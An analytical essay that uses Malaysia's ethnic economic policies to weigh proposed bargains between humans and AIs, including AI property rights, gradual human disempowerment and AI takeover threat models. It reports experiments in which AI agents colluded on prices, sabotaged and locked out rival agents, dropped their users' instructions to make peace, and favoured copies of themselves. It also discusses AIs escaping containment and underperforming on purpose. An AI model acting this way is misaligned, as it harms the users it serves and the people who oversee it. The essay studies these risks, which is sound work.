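| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Peace would give humans and AIs a combined payoff of 6,000 and war only 2,000, but each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack. Economists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

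Humans could make a modest concession by keeping most of what AIs produce but promising never to delete them. Salib and Goldstein show that this can solve the problem, for instance if humans get a payoff of 3,500 and the AIs get 1,500. The AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get from a war, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone.

However, this solution is fragile. It requires a total of more than 4,000, because humans must get more than 3,000 and AIs more than 1,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in their treatment leaves humans with less, and humans could reverse it later.

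Trade avoids this difficulty because both sides gain from it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange is worth 3 to the human and 3 to the AI. Without contracts, either party could do better by taking the goods without paying or the money without delivering. A court that enforces contracts removes that temptation. Courts could enforce millions of small bargains, such as computing time in return for a vaccine, but not a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other, because the winner of a war would control the courts or have abolished them.

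An attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 each, a side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent. Each side then does best by trading peacefully if the other does. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs legal rights would also help here, by signalling that humans intended to trade.

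Their model leaves out discounting. They write that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But with their own numbers, discounting can make the argument fail. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is the better choice only if the value falls by less than 0.06 per cent per exchange. That allows a discount rate of about 3 per cent a year if the two sides trade once a week, or almost 25 per cent if they trade every day. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but an impatient AI would be as dangerous to humans as an impatient ruler was to Uganda's Asians.

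The two sides must also expect the trade to have no fixed end. If both knew when human labour would become worthless, then once fewer than 1,667 exchanges were left, each side would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade. Each would then have reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if humans have nothing left to sell. They think that point may be a long way off, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI might pay humans to maintain its computers so that it could use its scarce chips for something it valued more.

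The argument depends on what the AIs are short of. Humans do not need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could save chips by hiring humans. But humans need energy, and Salib and Goldstein write that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

### Why the shares would have to change over time

A deal that satisfied both sides at the start might not satisfy them once the AIs had grown stronger. Salib and Goldstein use an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40 per cent.

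If the AIs later became strong enough to win nine wars out of ten, they could expect 72 per cent from a war, and humans only 8 per cent. An equal division would no longer keep the peace, because the AIs would want at least 72 per cent. A lasting agreement would therefore have to let the AIs' share rise as they grew stronger, which is a reason to plan for a gradual transfer from the beginning.

Humans who foresaw this might prefer to fight at once, because they could expect 40 per cent from a war now but at most 28 per cent from a settlement later. Salib and Goldstein call this temptation to strike a rising rival the "Thucydides Trap". Growth could remove the temptation. If total wealth had grown tenfold by then, even 8 per cent would be worth twice what humans could expect from fighting today. In Malaysia, foreign investors' percentage likewise fell while their holdings grew.

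Salib and Goldstein would also slow the shift in power. They suggest that AIs should have no right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. Without such limits, AIs could soon outnumber humans many times over, and humans would become the weaker side in a deal that began between rough equals.

### Assadi's argument from the fear of being next

Assadi wants a deal that would last even if humans had nothing to sell. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI training environments to leading AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in AI development continuing. But part of his proposal would not suit those developers, since an AI that can demand wages is worth less to its maker.

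In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited in January 2026), Assadi argues that AIs who owned property would be afraid to seize human property. His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. He thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

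He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took grain from the peasants. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the figure overstates the effect of the seizures.

Assadi thinks the same fear would protect humans who lived entirely on their investments. AIs would respect human property if they believed that a world in which the strong rob the weak would be dangerous for them too, even if they did not like humans, trade with them or share their values. He describes secure property as a "focal point", a rule that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to follow it. AIs that developed within the human economy would already be used to the rule.

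A rough calculation shows how much AIs would have to fear later seizure by newer AIs before they left human property alone. Suppose AIs own 90 per cent of everything. Taking the rest would raise their share to 100 per cent, but if it also created a risk that newer AIs would later take everything from them, they would gain on average only if that risk was below 10 per cent. If humans still owned half of everything, AIs would gain from seizure at any risk below 50 per cent. If humans owned 1 per cent, a risk of just over 1 per cent would be enough to deter the AIs. Humans would therefore be in most danger while they still owned a large share but could no longer defend it.

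Companies would have little reason to build AIs that had property rights and kept all their wages. Filan had earlier suggested that proposing such rights might be a hidden way of proposing a pause in AI development. Assadi told him that companies could train AIs to hand over much of their pay voluntarily, or the law could give each maker a share of less than 100 per cent in its AI. That legal share would be the closest equivalent to a Malaysian ownership quota, with the AI in place of the firm.

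The share might have to be large. If an AI costs $100 million to train and earns $50 million a year above its running costs for five years, its maker needs 40 per cent of those earnings to break even, ignoring interest. At 10 per cent, a figure Filan mentioned, the maker would recover only a quarter of the training cost.

Filan doubted the voluntary version, arguing that if companies can train AIs to give away their wages, they can presumably also train them not to rob humans, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that later AIs may drift away from the values of the first ones, and that property rights would then protect humans when training no longer did.

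### Whether AIs could single out useless owners

Filan's main objection was that AIs could tell humans apart from everyone else. Property rights are valuable because they encourage people to work and invest. Taking property from humans who did neither would not reduce output, and AIs that did useful work would have no reason to think they were next. By contrast, an American who imagines the seizure of Alaska could fear being next, because Americans are much like Alaskans.

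Assadi answered that every AI can expect to become useless one day. He asked Filan to imagine three kinds of AI, from the weakest to the strongest. The weakest kind works and saves, but newer AIs will eventually do its work better. It will then have property and no job, like the humans. If AIs had by then established that the strong may rob those who no longer work, this AI would lose its savings. An AI that foresaw this would defend the property of retired humans to protect its own.

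This reply assumes that AIs keep improving and that old ones cannot upgrade themselves. Filan described a future in which the best possible AIs did 60 per cent of the work and never became obsolete, while lesser AIs did the other 40 per cent. Assadi thought the lesser AIs might go on strike if the best ones robbed humans, which would raise the cost of labour. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could seize the others' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror could do with captured land. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, so AIs under threat could leave their attackers with nothing.

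Filan also observed that the hope of setting an example for stronger AIs does not lead people to treat animals well. Assadi first responded that animals do not respect one another's lives either. As Filan noticed, this misses the point, because the fear of being next is about what a stronger newcomer will do, regardless of how the victim behaves. Assadi's better response was that most people have never considered that AIs might one day judge them, whereas AIs will know from the start that newer AIs are coming.

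The histories of countries that dispossessed trading minorities partly support both men. Burma's government nationalised Burmese businesses as well as Indian ones. But Indonesia's ban on foreign shopkeepers gave indigenous shopkeepers little reason to worry, because it plainly didn't apply to them. Assadi's argument depends on AIs being unsure whether they would be among the dispossessed.

Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would itself divide them from humans. He notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804, when the new ruler ordered the killing of the remaining French. AIs that owned property and worked alongside humans would have less reason to see all humans as one enemy. He also considers whether AIs might coordinate so well that they did not need property rights among themselves, but doubts that they could remove every obstacle to agreement.

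### Partial expropriation

Malaysia took part of what Chinese owners would otherwise have had, whereas Assadi's argument is mainly about a strong group taking everything. Filan raised this difference late in the interview, when they discussed American policy towards the Cherokee.

By Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee to switch from hunting to modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would press them to exchange the rest for ploughs and training, and would then respect their borders. President Andrew Jackson later broke the treaties and removed the Cherokee. Assadi considers the removal cruel, and also irrational because other tribes learned that they could not trust the United States. He told Filan that Jefferson's plan, by contrast, was economically rational, but he did not say it was just.

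Filan replied that even Jefferson's plan involved some expropriation, and asked whether Assadi expected humans to survive but lose, say, 10 per cent of their property in a war. Assadi thought this much more likely if AIs had no property rights. In that case, he said, humans might end up like the Cherokee, with "less than we were supposed to get" but still something. Even if AIs have property rights, he expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose their property in them.

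Jefferson's plan for the Cherokee is the closest parallel to Malaysia's path in this debate, but it was far harsher. The Cherokee would have lost about nine-tenths of their land, while the old owners in the invented example of shares sold at par lose 20 per cent of their wealth.

AIs' fear that their own property would be taken next protects humans less well against limited losses of this kind. Planned investment in Malaysia recovered within a few years of the 1975 Act, so Bumiputera and foreign investors evidently did not expect the government to take everything soon. AIs could similarly impose a special tax on human property, or make human-owned companies issue cheap shares to AIs, without alarming one another very much.

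Assadi also gave Filan the example of the Mongols, who planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. The Mongols, like UMNO, could gain more from a productive population than from taking its property. Humans who produced nothing would not have this protection, because an AI that took their land and shares all at once would lose no future taxes on their work.

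Filan also worried that partial seizures could spread. Each AI might have only a small chance of starting one, perhaps 0.5 per cent, but once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start was 63 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but hoped that AIs would police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land.

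When Filan asked, Assadi put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at 5 to 10 per cent if AIs received property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. He was thinking aloud and changed his mind as he spoke. He thought much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that a single AI would rapidly outgrow the whole world economy, leaving it with nobody to fear and nothing to gain from respecting anyone else's property rights. His estimate covers only the worst outcomes, so it does not count a future in which AIs took half of all human property but left everyone alive and free.

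## Which of Malaysia's conditions would hold between humans and AIs

UMNO had practical reasons to leave Chinese Malaysians most of their property. It needed their firms and some of their votes, it could buy out foreign owners instead, and the economy was growing fast. How far these reasons would apply to humans and AIs would depend on whether humans governed AIs that did most of the work or AIs governed humans who owned much of the wealth.

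### Whether the stronger side would need the weaker

If humans governed, they could come to depend on AIs even more than Malays depended on Chinese shopkeepers and builders. Dependence protected a Chinese wholesaler because the state could not confiscate what he knew about his customers, but an AI's skills are stored in a computer file that its owner can copy. A government that seized an AI's savings could keep the AI working, or replace it with a copy that had no memory of the seizure. The AI would have some protection only if it could do worse work on purpose without its owner noticing.

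If AIs governed, humans would be safer for as long as they did useful work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that this would last. Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, because workers whose tasks went to machines moved on to other tasks. AI could take over those tasks as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills even before AI can do the work, since few people will train for years for a job that may disappear. In their simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so workers would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

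After that, humans would have only their property. Europe's landed aristocracies were in a similar position at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, which was land, and they dominated politics. The new industries needed enormous investment, so the aristocrats should have been able to buy into them, but within a century or two they had become a minor force, in many countries without a revolution.

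One reason was that factories and railways came to earn far more than farmland. Much of the growth came from newcomers who started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landlords also could not predict what a factory would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the gain. When the same site was a field, they could predict its yield and charge the tenant almost everything he could afford.

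Even small losses of this kind add up. If each wave of new industries leaves the old owners with 90 per cent of their previous share of total wealth, their share will have fallen by more than half after seven waves, and to less than a tenth of its original size after 22. Faster growth brings the waves closer together. A human landlord would probably know even less about what an AI could earn from a data centre than an English earl knew about cotton mills.

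Humans might also keep legal ownership but lose control. Bumiputera savers owned units in state-run trusts, but the trusts' managers decided how to vote the shares. People could similarly own companies whose AI managers made decisions too quickly for them to follow. A law requiring human owners might produce a new kind of Ali-Baba arrangement, in which a human lent their name to a business that an AI ran.

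The comparison with the aristocracy is weakened by the fact that industrialists could own what they earned, while AIs cannot own anything under current law. So when one human investor misses a profitable new industry, the profit goes to another human. Humans' total share will fall only if AIs gain property rights or come to control wealth that humans own on paper. The aristocrats' decline was also gentler than expropriation. Many of their descendants live more comfortably than the lords did, though with far less power over other people.

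The Malaysian state paid the market price to the British shareholders of companies that owned plantations in Malaysia, which is an encouraging precedent for human rentiers. But those shareholders lived beyond Malaysia's reach, and other foreign investors could see how the government treated them. If AIs governed every country, human rentiers could not sell their shares on an exchange outside the AIs' control, as the British shareholders could in London.

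### Whether AIs would split into factions

UMNO needed Chinese partners because Malay voters were divided. Human support would be valuable to AIs in the same way only if AIs competed with one another and humans could help one side win.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns against relying on AIs' own need for law to protect humans. A single AI might get so far ahead that it had no serious rivals. If there were several, they might jointly build a successor that represented all their goals. Even AIs that remained separate could respect one another's property without respecting human property. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from people, and AIs might think the same way about an AI that took land from humans. The supplement also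 imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. The human residents would eventually take over, though nobody could predict when.

The hen example works because everyone agrees on the difference between hens and people. Guive Assadi argues that it is less convincing if AIs vary widely in ability and the weaker ones fear being next. On Filan's podcast, Assadi added that a large gap in ability need not end property rights. Amazon can do many things an ice cream seller cannot, yet it does not seize his business. But Amazon operates under a government that would stop it from doing so.

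Filan thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major way to cooperate. He suggested that AIs might simulate a potential partner in detail to see whether it would cheat. Assadi agreed this would be useful, for example before starting a business with someone. He thought humans could take part too, if they had digital copies of their minds or AIs trained on records of their behaviour. He saw little point in AIs merging their minds.

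Experiments with current AIs show both cooperation and conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight AI agents played rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could exchange private messages, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny without messages by watching a public list. AIs might therefore act together at everyone else's expense without planning to.

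*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) finds that AI agents are more likely to collude when they are similar, deal with one another repeatedly and have the same goals. It recommends mixing agents built on different models and regularly adding new ones. A human government could require this in important markets. UMNO benefited from a similar division when the MCA and Gerakan competed for the same Chinese voters.

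Identical AIs can also fight. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model control of one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs, locking rivals out of their accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' work. This suggests that AIs could form rival camps just because they worked for different people, and humans might then find allies among them.

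But the way the fighting ended is less promising for those humans. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models Anthropic tested, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In many successful truces across the models, the agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to decide. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest over which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. A programming language is a small thing to concede, but an AI ally that gives up its human partner's interests to make peace with other AIs would be a poor substitute for a party in government.

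Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested which other AIs a model would favour. They put three models in an imaginary economy where each had to earn credits to avoid being shut down, and offered them choices that also affected another AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other AI's credits as highly as its own if that AI was a copy of itself or had similar goals, but less if it knew only that the other was a different model.

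A single word could change the results. GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to be shut down so that its "continuation" could receive 10,000 credits, but almost never so that its "fork" could, although the instructions said both had the same memory of the conversation. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models have no settled attitudes in this area.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every other AI. The main exception was one described as spending its spare credits on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. The other party was always an AI, so the experiment does not show how the models would have treated idle humans, such as rentiers. Fable also began to favour its own copies after the researchers told it they would judge each model by its average earnings over many runs. A rule that set one kind of AI against another could therefore create factions.

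Chinese Malaysians had a weak party in the ruling coalition after 1974. If humans governed, AIs would start with no partners of their own in government, since they cannot vote or hold office. AI companies lobby politicians, but they do it to protect their profits, and a company that owns an AI gains nothing from letting it keep its earnings.

### Whether anyone else could pay

Foreign ownership made it much easier to share wealth in Malaysia, because both Bumiputera and Chinese Malaysians could increase their shares as the foreign share shrank. Humans and AIs would have no third group to buy out. If a government bought AI companies, it would be buying them from human shareholders. Unclaimed energy and materials in space might one day allow both humans and AIs to gain, as the British estates did for Malaysia's two groups, but reaching those resources on a large scale would take a very long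 time.

Growth could partly serve the same purpose, because humans could get richer even as their share of total wealth fell. Suppose total wealth is 100, of which humans own 90 and AIs own 10. If the total grows by 20 per cent a year for 20 years, it will reach 3,834. Even if the human share falls from 90 to 5 per cent, humans will own 192, more than twice their original 90. Their wealth will have grown by almost 4 per cent a year, although nearly all the new wealth will have gone to AIs.

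The result depends heavily on the growth rate. The last column of the table gives the share humans would need after 20 years to own as much as they did at the start.

| Annual growth | Total wealth after 20 years | Value of a 5 per cent human share | Share humans need to still own 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 181 | 9 | 50% |
| 8% | 466 | 23 | 19% |
| 20% | 3,834 | 192 | 2.3% |

The NEP's planners assumed growth of about 8 per cent a year. After twenty years at that rate, a human share of 5 per cent would be worth only about a quarter of what humans originally owned. Growth would therefore make up for such a fall in the human share only if it were much faster than any large economy has sustained for twenty years.

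The example also assumes that a given amount of wealth always buys the same things. Factories can make more computers or clothes, but the supply of land is fixed. If the price of land rises in step with total wealth, it will go up 38-fold, and the 192 that humans own will buy only as much land as 5 did at the start. For anything in fixed supply, humans' percentage of total wealth matters more than the amount they own. People who already owned their land could keep it, and would gain from the higher price if they sold. Tenants would have to outbid AIs that had 364 times as much wealth as at the start.

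Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials in this way. Companies might also stop making goods for humans if AIs were much better customers. People could then have cheap entertainment and medical advances but struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which humans are richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces.

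The total of 192 also doesn't show how many people share it. A few investors could own most of it while everyone else had nothing to sell.

The example also leaves out votes and physical safety. Chinese Malaysians had citizenship as well as wealth, and their votes helped to change the government in 2018. But in May 1969, wealth did not protect shop owners from mobs, or from soldiers who fired into their shops. Humans with 5 per cent of a vast economy could probably hire excellent security, but the guards would presumably be AIs.

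### Whether promises would be credible

Malaysian owners could believe the government's promise not to confiscate their firms because the government would have lost investment, jobs and tax revenue by breaking it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the threat of such losses explains much of what any state does for its people. Governments have provided schools and extended political rights partly because they needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

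If AIs did most of the work, taxes on their output could replace taxes on people. AIs could also do much of the work of officials and police, and might detect a protest before it began. A government would then lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so have less need to satisfy taxpayers. They expect that elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AIs to draft the laws and even explain them.

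Malaysia became something of a rentier state after it created Petronas, but its government did not use the oil money to do without Chinese business. The government still needed voters, teachers, soldiers and shopkeepers. The state's partial independence from its citizens did not lead to expropriation, so humans might remain safe for a long time while AIs took over only some of the state's work.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income in response to automation, as many people would, would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. A Chinese Malaysian manufacturer who objected to the 1975 Act could put off building a factory, but someone living on a state income has nothing to withhold. Giving people shares instead might help a little, because a government would have to seize shares openly, whereas it could let a state income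 lose its value by not raising it with prices. Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to preserve human influence, including measuring its decline, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the decline.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including its own, for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. If progress stalled while humans still did a third of the work, governments would still need them. But a stall would probably end the rapid growth that might otherwise make up for humans' falling share.

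If AIs governed, humans would need a way to tell whether the AIs' promises were honest. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* argues that AIs might be able to read one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy. Humans would not be skilled enough to tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. AIs could then make credible commitments to one another but not to humans.

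Filan noted that developers can record an AI's training data and examine every part of its artificial brain, which nobody can do with a human. Better methods might make an AI's promise easier to check than a politician's, but current methods fall well short. Perrault and Wilder found that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning summaries sometimes showed almost no trace of what had changed its behaviour.

Another experiment tested whether reputation could replace inspection. When GPT-5.6 Sol learned that future partners would see its record, it gave other AIs more credits and more of the tasks they preferred. But it was just as willing as before to let another AI shut down in exchange for credits.

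A human government's promises to AIs would be no easier to believe. No court would enforce them under current law, and humans could change the law whenever they liked. Malaysia's ethnic preferences continued past 1990, when many people had expected them to end, even though the people they disadvantaged could vote, which AIs could not do.

### Speed, numbers and escape

Malaysia's government had time to correct its mistakes. For example, it softened the Industrial Co-ordination Act two years after passing it. That delay was short for a twenty-year policy, but a similar delay could be too long if AIs were in charge or rapidly gaining power.

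Recent work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, gives an idea of how fast AIs can work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version of the proof, with every step checked by computer, that one researcher and dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents then produced a much shorter version in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They reused 47 results from the first attempt instead of proving them again.

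AIs can also multiply much faster than any human population. Malays and other Bumiputera took more than half a century to grow from a slight majority to about two-thirds of Malaysia's people, while Anthropic went from dozens of agents to 1,000 in two months. But the agents needed computers to run on, and Martin reports that when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of capacity. A government that controlled the supply of computers could limit how quickly AIs multiplied.

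Each of the 1,000 agents had its own sealed-off computer with no internet access, and a program checked every command and file change before it took effect. The experiment shows that a very large team of AIs can do difficult work within limits that humans set. It is weaker evidence of how AIs would behave if nobody could enforce the limits. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes real cases in which agents coordinated without permission, and argues that a group of AIs can be unsafe even if its members seem safe individually.

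Large numbers of identical AIs might also change their behaviour at once. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a project the same name. This matters for Filan's worry that one AI might start seizing human property and others might follow. If AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one will start a seizure rises with their number, but the others can try to stop it. If they always decide alike, a seizure is no more likely than with a single AI, but all of them will take part.

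Chinese Malaysians who disliked the NEP could send their savings abroad or leave. Those who did protected themselves and deprived the government of money and skills. Humans could do the same only while some countries remained under human control. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push all countries to give AIs more power, since a country that refused might fall behind economically and militarily. If every country did so, humans would have nowhere to move or send their savings.

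AIs might find it easier than Chinese Malaysians to leave the country. A copy could quickly move abroad over the internet, so a government that taxed AIs too heavily might lose them to a more generous one. But their owners would have to agree, or the AIs would have to escape, which sealed-off computers are meant to prevent.

Expelling Chinese Malaysians would have been dangerous partly because a group that cannot leave may still be able to fight. Assadi pointed out to Filan that weak groups have often inflicted losses on their conquerors, as insurgencies do. Filan suggested that humans could do more damage if AIs owned more valuable equipment, although AIs might also be much better at guarding it.

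Every condition in the table was at least partly present in Malaysia. Only dependence is clearly present in either AI case, and it would protect AIs governed by humans but not humans governed by AIs.

| Condition | Humans govern, AIs do most of the work | AIs govern, humans own much of the wealth |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side needs the weaker side's work | Present, though owners can copy an AI's skills | Unknown; absent if humans only own property |
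| The weaker side has partners in government | Absent; AIs have no votes or party | Unknown; depends on whether AIs split into factions |
| A third group can give up wealth | Absent; owners of AI companies are human | Absent |
| Growth is fast enough to make up for a smaller share | Unknown | Unknown; would not create more land |
| Breaking a promise is costly or impossible | Absent under current law | Unknown; depends on whether AIs fear for their own property |
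| Change is slow enough to correct mistakes | Unknown; humans could limit the supply of computers | Absent at the speed AIs already work |
| Members of the weaker side can leave | Unknown; owners can prevent it | Absent if AIs govern every country |
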